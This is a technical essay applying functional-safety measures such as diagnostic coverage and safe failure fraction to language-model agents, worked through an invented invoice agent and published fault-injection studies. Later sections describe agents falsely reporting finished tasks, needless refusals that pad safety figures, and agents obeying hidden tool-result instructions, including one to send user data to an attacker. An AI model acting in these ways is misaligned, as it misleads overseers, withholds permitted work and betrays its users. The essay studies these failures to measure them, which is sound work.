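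The objection is convincing for the standard's own figures. A language model's wrong answers do not belong in the Route 1H calculation, because the tables behind it concern hardware. But the standard's alternative, relying on a well-run development process, is weak for a language model because it is based on experience with software that people write to a specification. According to TR 5469, functions based on machine learning depend less on a specification and more on the data that shaped them. Meeting requirements designed for software written to a specification therefore gives much less reason to believe that a language model will rarely fail.

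### A probability for a stated pattern of use

The phrase "in general" also allows exceptions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why a program with fixed faults can still have a failure probability. The program fails whenever it receives an input that triggers a fault, and the failures are uncertain because its users cannot predict when such an input will arrive.

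A proposal that builds on IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people near machinery, uses similar reasoning. Such a sensor can miss a person in fog even when all its parts work, so its chance of failing depends on how often there is fog.

For a language model, let p(x) be the share of demands that consist of input x, and q(x) the probability that the model gets x wrong. The probability of a wrong answer on the next demand is then

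P(failure) = Σ p(x) q(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input has a q(x) of either 0 or 1. One that chooses its words at random can have values in between. If every error is dangerous and c(x) is the probability that a checker catches an error on x in time, then coverage is

DC = Σ p(x) q(x) c(x) / Σ p(x) q(x)

Suppose a model always misreads the total on invoice layouts B and C, and never on any other layout. Layout B makes up 2% of invoices and layout C 1%, so the model is wrong on 3% of invoices. If a checker catches every error on B and none on C, its coverage is two thirds, and errors on 1% of all invoices go undetected.

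If the shares of B and C swap while the model and the checker stay the same, the model is still wrong on 3% of invoices, but coverage falls to one third and the share of invoices with undetected errors doubles to 2%.

A language model therefore has diagnostic coverage, but that coverage is a property of the model, the checker and the pattern of use together. The transmitter's coverage also depends on its application, but the language model's depends on it much more, because a routine change such as a new supplier can change the coverage.

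### How many demands a claim needs

The usual way to support a very low failure probability is to run the component on representative demands and observe no failures. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of passing n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴, a tester needs enough demands that a component with p = 10⁻⁴ would have passed them all with a probability of at most 5%:

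n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

The same calculation gives the number of failure-free demands for other claims.

| Claimed upper limit per demand | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Supporting a claim of a failure probability ten times lower requires ten times as many test demands, so Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone cannot support claims of extremely small failure probabilities, such as one failure in a billion hours.

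A component also has a good chance of passing only if it is considerably better than claimed. If its true failure probability is 10⁻⁵, ten times better than the claimed 10⁻⁴, it has about a 74% chance of completing 29,956 demands without a failure. A tester who decides beforehand to allow one failure needs about 47,400 demands.

Current language models are often far from this range. A model that gets 1% of invoice totals wrong would average one failure in the first hundred invoices. Its developer would do better to estimate the error rate by counting errors. If the model made 10 errors in 1,000 representative invoices, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.5% to 1.8%.

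Coverage cannot be estimated from a test without failures, because the checker has nothing to catch and its coverage would be zero divided by zero. The estimate requires a sample of failures that resembles those in service, and collecting that sample takes more demands as the model improves. At an error rate of 1%, 30,000 invoices yield about 300 errors, but at 0.01% they yield only about 3.

The arithmetic also assumes that the demands are independent and representative. Invoices often arrive in batches from the same supplier, so an error tied to one layout may occur fifty times in a row or not at all. The problem is worse for a protective function such as the valve's controller, which faces a demand only when the pressure rises, and that may happen less than once a year. Thirty thousand ordinary days would not count as demands, so the tester would have to simulate demands and show that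 the simulation resembles real pressure rises. TR 5469 warns that machine learning can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions, which are the conditions a safety function exists to handle.

### Why a new version restarts the count

A new model version invalidates the count because it can fail on inputs the old one handled correctly. With conventional software, an engineer can sometimes argue that a change to one module leaves the others alone. That argument is hard to make for a language model, because retraining can change answers to inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. TR 5469 lists the "non-separability of particular system behaviour" among the problems of verifying AI. It also notes that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what people tested.

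A company that processes 100 invoices a day needs 300 days to reach 30,000. If its supplier replaces the model every six months, the company collects about 18,200 invoices per version. Even if the model makes no errors on them, the company can claim a failure rate no lower than 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per invoice, and only when that version is about to be replaced.

A stored test set shortens the wait. If the company keeps 30,000 invoices together with their correct totals, it can quickly run a new version on them. The count restarts, but nobody has to find the correct answers again. This works only while the stored invoices still resemble the incoming ones and nobody has used them to tune the model or the prompt. Reusing stored tests is harder for an agent, because its actions affect what it sees next, and a recorded session contains only the replies to the old version's actions.

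When the use changes, the count has to start again, even if the model stays the same. In the example above, the total error rate stays at 3% when the layouts change places, but a new supplier with an unfamiliar layout could raise it to any level, and past invoices contain no evidence about that layout.

### The oracle behind formal bounds

A failure-free record also depends on the oracle that judges each answer. If the oracle misses half of all errors, 30,000 demands without an observed failure support an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the probability of failure per demand, instead of 10⁻⁴. If the oracle misses every error of a certain kind, the record supports no limit for that kind.

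The opposite mistake, counting correct answers as failures, also creates extra work. If an answer key had the 3% error rate that Singh and colleagues estimated for their text records, about 900 of 30,000 correct answers would look like failures, and somebody would have to examine each one. Checking all 30,000 answers by hand, at two minutes each, would take 1,000 hours.

Formal methods for bounding the probability of a wrong answer also need an oracle. In *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) use a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them) to define a population of questions. They test a model on a random sample of these questions and calculate a confidence interval for its probability of answering correctly. The interval applies to questions generated this way, with the graph as the oracle. If a fact in the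 graph is outdated, an answer that repeats it counts as correct.

*BEAVER* (2025) explores the possible continuations of a prompt and adds up their probabilities to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that the output satisfies a constraint. These bounds have no sampling error, but the constraint has to be a rule that a program can check as the output grows. A ban on a certain word is easy to express in this form, but a rule that the total must match the invoice can be expressed only if somebody has already supplied the right total.

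These bounds are mathematically valid for the chosen questions or constraint. They do not show that the constraint captures what users mean by a correct answer, or that the questions resemble those in service. For semantic errors, showing this is usually harder than deriving the bounds.

### Keeping the model outside the safety function

Some engineers would avoid the problem by leaving the language model unrated and relying on an independent conventional safeguard. The scope of TR 5469 includes this arrangement, in which safety functions without AI protect equipment that an AI controls. A model might recommend process settings while a conventional transmitter, controller and valve protect the vessel. The engineer can then calculate coverage, safe failure fraction and PFD for the safeguard in the usual way, and needs no oracle for the model's recommendations.

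The model still affects the risk, because its mistakes can make the safeguard act more often. Suppose the pressure used to reach 2.6 bar once every two years. With a safeguard that fails on one demand in 150, the vessel would go unprotected once in 300 years on average. If bad recommendations raise the pressure to that level four times a year, the interval shrinks to about 38 years. The safeguard is then also needed more than once a year, so the stricter rules on diagnostic timing apply.

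However, the operators can measure this effect without judging any recommendations. Every demand appears in the pressure record, so they can count the demands and compare the total with the number assumed in the safety calculation. If demands become too frequent, the operators can restrict the model or switch it off.

An independent safeguard is therefore the best available option wherever one is possible. It requires a hazard that instruments can measure, a limit that engineers know in advance and a safe state that the system can reach in time. The model must also have no control over the safeguard. If it can change a valve's trip setting or write the code for it, the model becomes part of the safety function.

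Many uses of language models do not meet these conditions. A payment program can refuse payments above 5,000 or to bank accounts not on file, which limits the damage from a single error. But it will still pay 1,200.00 on an invoice for 1,440.00, because both amounts are within the limit. To catch that mistake, a checker has to read the invoice, which is the task the company gave the model.

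## An invoice agent: counting safe, detected and undetected failures

Suppose the company adds a checker that reads each invoice a second time. What follows is a constructed example with invented numbers.

Over one quarter, an agent receives 10,000 invoices. Its job is to read each one, look up the purchase order and prepare a payment. It declines 100 invoices that it should have processed and passes them to a clerk. A checker holds 440 of the prepared payments. Clerks review these and confirm that 240 are wrong. The other 200 are false alarms. The program pays the remaining 9,460 invoices without further review. For now, every wrong payment counts as a dangerous failure and every needless refusal as a safe one.

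The transmitter's figures came from failure rates per hour, but counts work just as well. Rausand also interprets diagnostic coverage as the probability that a diagnostic detects a failure, given that one has occurred.

The company's log shows 100 safe failures and 240 dangerous detected failures. To estimate the number of dangerous undetected failures, the company draws 1,000 of the 9,460 unflagged invoices at random, and an auditor compares each payment with the original document and the purchase order. The auditor finds that six of the payments (0.6%) are wrong.

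Missed errors ≈ 9,460 × 6 / 1,000 ≈ 57

DC ≈ 240 / (240 + 57) ≈ 81%

SFF ≈ (100 + 240) / (100 + 240 + 57) ≈ 86%

Like faults found in a proof test, the six errors that the auditor found still count as undetected.

### Why the audit has to sample unflagged invoices

The clerks reviewed the 440 flagged payments and confirmed 240 errors, so an alarm is right 55% of the time. Their review doesn't cover the other 9,460 payments. Coverage would be 100% if none of those were wrong and 19% if 1,000 were, but the clerks' results would be the same in both cases.

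Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study the same problem in document search, where a filter selects items for human review and later stages never see the rest. They prove that labels on the selected items, even combined with unlimited unlabelled data, cannot give any useful upper limit on how much the filter missed.

They also prove that to show fewer than m relevant items remain among N₀ excluded ones, an auditor must inspect at least on the order of N₀/m of them, even if none of those inspected is relevant. For the invoices, an auditor who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 57 errors remain must inspect about 480 unflagged invoices and find no errors. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 10 remain, the auditor must inspect about 2,450 and again find none.

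These guarantees hold only if the checker and the audit rule were fixed before anyone saw the audit labels. If a developer uses the six errors to retune the checker, the company needs a fresh sample to measure the new version.

Complaints are a poor substitute for an audit. A supplier who receives 1,200.00 on an invoice for 1,440.00 will probably call, but may not report an overpayment of the same size. Zhao points out that user feedback in general is selective, so an analyst needs a model of which outcomes people report.

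Hardware engineers face a similar difficulty with field data. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 6 adds an annex on estimating failure rates from field feedback, with separate clauses for detected and undetected failures.

### How wide the interval is

Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% interval for the error rate comes from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the rate p at which an auditor would have only a 2.5% chance of finding six errors or fewer:

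Σ C(1000, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k from 0 to 6

This gives an upper limit of p = 1.30%. At the lower limit, 0.22%, the chance of finding six or more is 2.5%. Among 9,460 invoices, these limits correspond to 123 and 21 missed errors, so coverage could be between 66% and 92%, and the safe failure fraction between 73% and 94%. The 240 detected errors add no uncertainty for this quarter because clerks reviewed every flag.

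The interval does not account for mistakes by the auditor. It is also slightly too wide, because the binomial formula is meant for samples from an unlimited population, and the audit covered more than a tenth of the unflagged invoices.

A smaller audit can be badly misleading. If the true error rate among unflagged invoices is 0.6%, an auditor who checks only 100 has a 55% chance of finding no errors and estimating coverage at 100%. The exact interval for 0 in 100 extends to 3.6%, or about 340 missed errors, so coverage could be as low as 41%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes this effect for recall, which is the share of relevant documents that a search retrieves and has the same formula as coverage. He adds that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to keep the sample small, since a small sample is less likely to include a miss.

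Lawyers who search large document collections for evidence have made a related mistake. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's fixation on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. That margin applies to elusion, the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The margin for recall is several times larger, as *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns. If an auditor checked 2,400 unflagged invoices and found 14 errors, the interval for coverage would still run from 72% to 89%. At two minutes per invoice, that audit would take 80 hours.

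The company can get a more precise estimate from the same hours by dividing the unflagged invoices into groups, such as known and new suppliers, and sampling more heavily where it expects errors to vary most. It then has to weight each group's result by the group's size. Webber recommends such stratification when relevant items are more common in some groups than in others.

### What counts as one failure

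The 81% figure is per invoice. Counting individual fields, agent steps or whole payment runs instead would change it.

The invoice is a better unit for counting failures here than the field because the harm comes from wrong payments, although the field is convenient for a developer. Suppose the agent extracts eight fields per invoice. Invoices with several wrong fields are easier to catch because their amounts no longer add up. If the 240 detected invoices have three wrong fields each and the 57 missed ones have one each, coverage by field is 720 / 777, or 93%. If the company pays its invoices in 100 runs of 100 and the missed errors fall at random, about 44 runs contain at least one.

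Agent tests also differ in which tasks they count. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) reports unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of the runs that reached a point where it was possible, depending on the model. Between 35% and 49% of tasks failed before that point, often because the agent could not navigate a website or log in. If 40% of a model's tasks ended early, an unsafe rate of 49% over the rest would be 29% over all tasks. A more capable model that gets stuck less often could therefore cause more harm per task at the same reported rate.

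Coverage also depends on which errors count as dangerous. Suppose the company counts only errors above 100 euros, and 180 of the detected errors and 2 of the 6 audited ones exceed that amount. The estimate of missed dangerous errors falls from 57 to 19 and coverage rises to 90%, although the agent and the checker have not changed. The interval widens to between 73% and 99% because it is now based on two audited errors.

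The last choice is whether to measure failures per demand or per hour. The agent makes 57 undetected errors in 10,000 demands, or 5.7 × 10⁻³ per invoice, which is in the SIL 2 band for functions that act less than about once a year. This agent acts almost five times an hour, so the hourly bands would apply. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) places SIL 1 at about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the proposal that builds on IEC TS 62998-1, converts one unit into the other. If L is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour, the probability P of a safe output must satisfy

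P > 1 − L / D

With L = 10⁻⁵ and 4.6 invoices an hour, the agent would be allowed one undetected error in about 460,000 invoices. It makes one in about 176, roughly 2,600 times the allowed rate. The agent therefore seems to reach SIL 2 when measured in one unit but falls far short of SIL 1 when measured in the other. Neither result is a valid SIL claim for a language model, but the comparison shows that a figure without its unit can be very misleading.

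*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, compares typical AI accuracy, 80% to 99%, directly with SIL 4, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. This comparison ignores how often the model acts. A model with 99% accuracy produces about 10⁻⁶ wrong outputs per hour if it acts once a year, and 36 per hour if it acts every second. Both rates exceed the SIL 4 limit, but by very different margins. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) avoids the problem by stating both the classifier's failure rate and the car's limit per image. A classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car where the limit is one failure in 10⁹.

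### When refusals and false alarms count as safe

The calculation so far excludes the 200 false alarms. An analyst rating the agent alone would leave them out, because the agent had those invoices right and the checker was wrong. If the agent and checker are rated as one component, the analyst could count the false alarms as safe failures, since each one stopped a payment needlessly. Counting them raises the safe failure fraction from 86% to 90%.

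This rule raises the safe failure fraction most for imprecise checkers. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that look for invented references in papers, finds that when 2% of references are invented, only about 16% of even the best tools' flags are correct. If the invoice checker were that imprecise, its 240 correct flags would come with 1,260 false alarms. With the same 57 missed errors, the safe failure fraction would be 97%, and the clerks would have more than three times as many payments to review.

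Needless refusals have the same effect. If the agent declines another 800 invoices that it would have processed correctly, the safe failure fraction becomes (900 + 240) / (900 + 240 + 57), or 95%. Coverage stays at 81%, and the company still pays 57 wrong amounts. Adding safe failures inflates the fraction in hardware too, but a manufacturer has to redesign a circuit to add them. An instruction in the prompt to decline whenever unsure may be enough to add them to a language model.

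Training can have the opposite effect, turning some safe failures into dangerous ones in applications where refusing is harmless. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families, in which models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers.

Whether a refusal is safe depends on what happens to the declined item. A declined invoice goes to a clerk, and the worst likely result is a late fee. Suppose instead that the agent sorts patients' messages by urgency, with the same counts as before, and a declined message waits in a general queue until morning. If 30 of the 100 declined messages come from patients who need help that night, those 30 refusals are dangerous. Staff see them in the queue only after the deadline, so they count as undetected. Coverage falls to 240 / 327, or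 73%, and the safe failure fraction falls to 310 / 397, or 78%.

Extra refusals now make both figures worse. With 900 refusals and the same 30% urgent, coverage is 42% and the safe failure fraction is 73%. If each refusal alerted a nurse who called back within minutes, all 900 could count as safe again. The definition of a safe failure should therefore include the fallback and its response time. In a customer-support example, Zhao similarly requires the assessor to state whether handing a case to a person is acceptable and how to classify unfinished conversations.

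### Safe failure fraction against undetected errors per task

A simpler measure is the number of undetected dangerous errors per task, here 57 in 10,000 invoices. The table compares it with diagnostic coverage and the safe failure fraction. The last two rows show two more invented cases.

| Case | Needless refusals | Detected errors | Missed errors | Coverage | Safe failure fraction | Missed errors per 1,000 invoices |
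|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 240 | 57 | 81% | 86% | 5.7 |
| 800 more needless refusals | 900 | 240 | 57 | 81% | 95% | 5.7 |
| Better model, lower coverage | 100 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 87% | 2.0 |
| Worse model, higher coverage | 100 | 1,800 | 200 | 90% | 90% | 20.0 |

A company would pick the agent that sends out the most wrong payments if it chose by coverage, and the agent that needlessly refuses 900 invoices if it chose by safe failure fraction. Only the last column ranks the better model first.

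In hardware, the argument for a cap based on the safe failure fraction is that it guards against wrong failure rates. That argument does not apply to the invoice company, which has counted its own errors. A new supplier or model version can still make the company's estimate wrong, but it can change the mix of failures as well as their number, so the safe failure fraction would offer no protection.

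An agent that declined every invoice would have no missed errors, so the company should report needless refusals per task alongside the number of missed errors. Developers can also still use coverage to tell whether the checker is weak or the agent makes too many errors, which they can't tell from the number of missed errors alone.

Coverage and missed errors are not independent evidence, though. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves an identity for choosing which model answers to review. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, R the share of those errors selected for review and b the share of all answers selected, then the error rate among the unreviewed answers is

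π (1 − R) / (1 − b)

For the 9,900 payments that the agent prepared, π is 3.0%, R is 81% and b is 4.4%, so the identity gives 0.6%, which matches the rate the auditor found. A vendor who advertises both high coverage and a low rate of missed errors on the same data is therefore making the same claim twice. The identity also shows why raising coverage prevents more wrong payments when errors are common. Raising it from 81% to 90% would prevent about 27 wrong payments here, but fewer than 3 if the agent made a tenth as many errors.

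In Zhao's template for such a claim, a company accepts a given version of a billing-support service only if the upper 95% confidence limit on the probability of a serious failure is below a hypothetical 2.5% per conversation. The template includes the users, the unit, the severity and the version. To support the claim, the developer would need at least 119 independent, representative conversations without a serious failure. The invoice agent would meet a similar limit, since the one-sided 95% upper limit on its missed errors is about 1.1% of invoices.

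### Published figures for language-model systems

Nobody appears to have published a safe failure fraction for a language-model system. Figures that resemble diagnostic coverage do exist, usually under other names.

*It's Not the Size* (2026) calculates a "Verification Catch Rate" for three small models whose outputs pass through a verification step. Across all runs, 16 tasks fell short of the full score, and the verifier had triggered a retry in 10 of them, a rate of 62.5% (exact 95% confidence interval 35% to 85%). The rate varied widely by model. The verifier caught 7 of 7 defective tasks with LLaMA, 3 of 4 with Gemma and none of 5 with Qwen. The retries with LLaMA did not repair the defects, so these would count as detected only if the system then withheld the output.

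*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures what share of false successes a detector catches. A false success is a run in which the agent reports finishing a task that it has not finished. When each method could flag 5% of runs, a small text classifier caught 51% of false successes and the strongest language-model judge caught 6%. At a flag rate of 10%, the classifier caught 72% and the judge 13%. A checker's coverage figure therefore means little without its flag rate. At the 10% rate, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, which implies that about 7% of all runs were false successes. By the identity above, about 2% of the unflagged runs were also false successes.

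Attempts to set SIL-like targets are further from producing a usable number. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the development techniques behind a software SIL are insufficient for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes three separately certified layers around an agent, each with a bound on the probability that it meets its contract.

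Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models with twelve metrics adapted from safety-critical engineering, which do not include coverage or safe failure fraction. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations, weighted at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If the invoice agent's 57 missed errors were its only violations, with 40 of low, 15 of medium and 2 of high severity, it would score 0.998. They keep this score out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters. But a score of 0.998 can also hide the two high-severity errors, so separate counts for each severity would be more informative. They also give the SIL 4 limit as a probability below 10⁻⁵ without naming a unit, whereas the standard's low-demand band for SIL 4 runs from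 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand.

*Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, provides the closest counterpart to diagnostic coverage. It defines coverage and detection latency for systems that monitor language models in service. The draft defines a fault as a deliberate shift in a rate, such as a rise in the share of unsupported answers, so its coverage does not measure how many individual wrong answers a monitor catches.

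The invoice company can estimate coverage by auditing the documents it keeps. Gaikwad calls coverage "not measurable from production records" because undetected faults leave no trace there, which is true of a log of alarms but too strong for records that can be audited. A companion draft, *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (2026), has testers introduce the faults themselves, so the total number is known. It requires at least 20 trials for each combination of fault type, size, time profile and load, and sets no pass mark. If a monitor detected 19 of 20 such faults, the exact 95% confidence interval for its coverage would run from 75% to 99.9%.

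## Injected faults: flipped bits and false tool results

Fault injection means planting faults deliberately, as Gaikwad's testers do. Testers already know where the planted errors are, so they don't have to audit unflagged cases to find them. If the invoice company puts a wrong total into 100 prepared payments and its checker flags 90 of them, the checker's coverage of these planted errors is 90%. The figure applies to real invoices only if real errors are about as easy to catch as the planted ones.

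### Coverage as a weighted average

In *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems* (1969), a paper on computers that replace their own failed parts, Bouricius, Carter and Schneider defined coverage as the probability that the system recovers, given that a fault has occurred. Diagnostic coverage in IEC 61508 is narrower because it requires only detection.

A conditional probability of this kind depends on which faults occur. In the 1990s, Powell, Arlat and colleagues worked out how to estimate it from injection experiments. Their weighted estimator divides the faults into classes and multiplies each class's detection share by its frequency in service:

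C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Here cᵢ is the share of injected faults in class i that the system detects, and wᵢ is the share of faults occurring in service that belong to class i. The weights add up to 1.

An injection experiment supplies only the detection shares. The weights have to come from field records or an audit, and injecting more faults does not make them more accurate. An experimenter who divides all detected faults by all injected faults is weighting each class by the number of faults he or she chose to inject in it.

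### Flipped bits in GPU instructions

A language model runs on physical chips, so it can also fail the way a transmitter does. A particle strike or voltage fluctuation can flip a bit, called a soft error. This is a random hardware failure, so the standard's terms apply literally, even if the result is a fluent wrong answer.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the instructions of a graphics processor (GPU) while it ran six small models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. They sorted the runs into masked faults, where the output was unchanged; detected errors, where the program crashed or stopped; and silent data corruptions, where the program finished normally with a different output.

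Each model was run 4,000 times with between one and eight flipped bits. On average, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced a different output with one flip, and 85.6% did with eight. Most of the increase came from crashes. Silent corruptions, in which a run finishes with a wrong output, increased much more slowly, possibly because more runs crashed before they could finish.

In another 3,000 single-flip runs per model, the researchers counted exactly 200 silent corruptions. They do not make clear whether this is the total for all six models, which would be 1.1% of runs, or the count for each model, which would be 6.7%. The lower figure is more consistent with their results by bit position. Flips in the low-order bits caused silent corruption in less than 1% of runs, and flips in the middle bits in 0.3% to 1.15%. The rate reached 23% to 24% only for bit 30 on the GPT2 and Llama models. Bit 30 is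 the highest bit of the exponent in a 32-bit floating-point number, and in one run flipping it turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

If 1.1% of runs end in silent corruption and 21.7% fail in some way, about 5% of the failures are silent. Assuming that every failure is dangerous and every crash counts as detected, coverage is about 95% without any checker. Counting the masked faults as safe would give a safe failure fraction of 98.9%, but the 2010 edition excludes failures that have no effect, so the fraction would also be about 95%. These figures are rough because they combine two experiments.

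Chai and colleagues also tested a weighted sum of the same form as the coverage estimator. They measured how often a flip in each type of instruction made the model fail, multiplied each rate by that type's share of executed instructions, and added the results. For types they had not measured, they used the average of similar types. The sum differed from the directly measured failure rate by less than 7% for the smallest model, GPT2, but by 29.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, and it tended to be too high. They attribute the differences mainly to dependencies between instructions. A weighted sum can therefore be wrong even when its weights come from an exact count, as they did here.

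### The fault-free output as a reference

A researcher can see what a flipped bit changed by comparing the model's output with the same model's output without the fault. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, had the model always choose its most probable next token (a word or part of one), so that any difference comes from the flipped bit.

One study tested three models with up to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks, flipping one bit per run. Average accuracy across the models fell by up to 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and up to 5.01 points on tasks with longer answers, such as writing code.

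The damage depended on when and where the bit flip occurred. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi model fell from 84.00% to 79.35% when the flip affected the computation of the first token of the answer. Accuracy did not fall when the flip came later, because the first token had already determined the answer. Flips also did more damage in the last three or four layers of a model than in earlier ones, because later layers can correct errors made in earlier layers. An estimate of coverage in service would therefore need to weight faults by time and location as well as by type.

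The fault-free output is a readily available and exact reference for what the fault changed, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right. Chai and colleagues count any changed token as a corruption, so they would count a change in an invoice total from 1,440.00 to 1440.00, even though the amount is the same. When a fault is masked, the output is unchanged but may still be wrong. On sound hardware, GPT2 solves only 1.14% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, so almost all its answers are wrong whether or not a bit flips. Huang and colleagues found a similar limit when they measured accuracy in languages the models handle poorly, where the models were close to guessing and the faults had little measurable effect.

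This method is therefore suited to finding semantic errors that damaged hardware adds to a model's output, but it cannot find errors the model makes on sound hardware, because the reference output already contains them.

### Flipped weights in agents

In an agent, a hardware fault can spread from step to step, or the agent can notice the damage and recover. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight for each faulted run and left it corrupted until the run ended. They flipped two because many GPUs correct single flipped bits in memory. They did 6,814 runs on 218 tasks from three benchmarks. HomeBench has the model control smart-home devices, AgentDojo exposes tool-calling agents to malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, and Agentic Misalignment puts agents in situations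 where they might choose a harmful action.

Many of the resulting errors were obvious. On AgentDojo, 1.3% to 11.3% of faulted runs, depending on the model, contained a token storm, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. No agent recovered from one. Agents recovered from 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls, for instance by noticing that the change they had requested had not happened. Simple checkers could catch both kinds of error. Catching token storms early would also save money, because faults raised average output by 38% and runs with storms accounted for 96% of the increase.

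Other faults led to valid but wrong actions, including a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction and an escalation sent to the wrong place. These are semantic errors with a hardware cause. Rubey and colleagues say that "a few" faults had this effect but don't give the proportion, so nobody can calculate coverage from their results.

The outputs of these agents also vary on sound hardware, so the fault may not be the cause of a wrong action in a faulted run. To measure the effect of the faults, the researchers ran each task 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with a different random fault each time. On HomeBench, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B was 75.6% in the clean runs and 71.4% in the faulted ones. The faults thus added a net 4.2 errors per 100 runs to the 24.4 that occurred without them. Attributing all 28.6 errors to the faults would have overstated their effect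 almost sevenfold.

Ten clean runs and 20 faulted ones are enough only when the results are averaged over many tasks. For a single task with these error rates, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 33 points. Some of the study's other comparisons are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% in one model and fell slightly in the other two, which could be ordinary variation. Qwen3.8-27B's rate of malformed tool calls under faults was 61.4%, which seems too high to result from changing one weight among 27 billion, but the researchers give no rate for clean runs to compare it with. They call for more rigorous statistics to distinguish the effects of faults from normal variability.

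Averages over random faults can also hide a single harmful one. Across all faults, malicious instructions succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% in the clean runs. The researchers then took one fault that had made an attack succeed and repeated it on all the AgentDojo tasks. The success rate of attacks rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, while the share of tasks the agent completed correctly went from 56.0% to 58.0%. A checker that tested only whether the agent had done its task would therefore have missed the damage. Because the researchers picked this fault for its effect, they cannot say how common such faults are.

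### False but plausible tool results

Even when the hardware is sound, a tool can give an agent false information. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents software for testing how agents handle this. The software runs an agent with its real tools and records their responses, then repeats the run using the recorded responses with one of them altered. Mazumder and Lia tested four models, one of them in two configurations, on 12 fault types with 10 scenarios each. The table gives the average number of scenarios passed.

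| Group | Injected fault | Passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout | 8.6 |
| | Error message | 9.4 |
| | Permission refused | 8.8 |
| | Field renamed or missing | 10.0 |
| Data quality | Outdated value | 5.0 |
| | Contradictory values from two tools | 5.2 |
| | Answer to a different question | 4.6 |
| | Empty result without an error | 4.2 |
| Security | Hidden instruction in the response | 10.0 |
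| | Hidden instruction in the tool's description | 9.2 |
| | Fabricated fact | 9.8 |
| | Instruction to send user data to an attacker | 7.8 |

The average is 9.2 passes for execution faults and 4.75 for data-quality faults. Execution faults mostly produce an error message or no response, while data-quality faults produce results that look normal.

An agent can pass without detecting the fault, because fixed rules determine the result from what the agent did afterwards. If a tool response contains a hidden instruction, the agent passes by not carrying it out, even if it never noticed it. In one data-quality scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. DeepSeek passed by pointing out that the figure was old and adding a newer one. GPT-4.1 mini also passed, but its quoted answer gives only the 2024 figure.

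A language-model judge separately labels whether the agent said something was wrong. The judge agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. However, Mazumder and Lia do not report a detection rate for each fault type. They report only that, according to the judge, the agent treated faulty data as correct in 52% of runs, although 77% of runs passed.

The two measures conflict even for execution faults. The judge gave this label to only 4% of the security runs, so the overall rate of 52% means that about 76% of runs in the other two groups combined had it. Even if every data-quality run had the label, more than half of the execution-fault runs must have had it too, yet 92% of all execution-fault runs passed. Mazumder and Lia treat the judge's figure as an upper bound and the rules as the main result, but neither is an estimate of diagnostic coverage.

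The pass rates can still show how much the weights matter. Suppose they were detection shares and only execution and data-quality faults occurred. With the same agents and test results, the weighted total would vary with the mix of faults in service. If 90% were execution faults, the total would be 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 47.5%, or about 88%. It would be about 70% with equal numbers of both and about 52% with 90% data-quality faults.

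A company could easily get these weights wrong by taking them from its logs, which record timeouts and error messages but not outdated or irrelevant results. It would then give data-quality faults a weight near zero and arrive at 92%.

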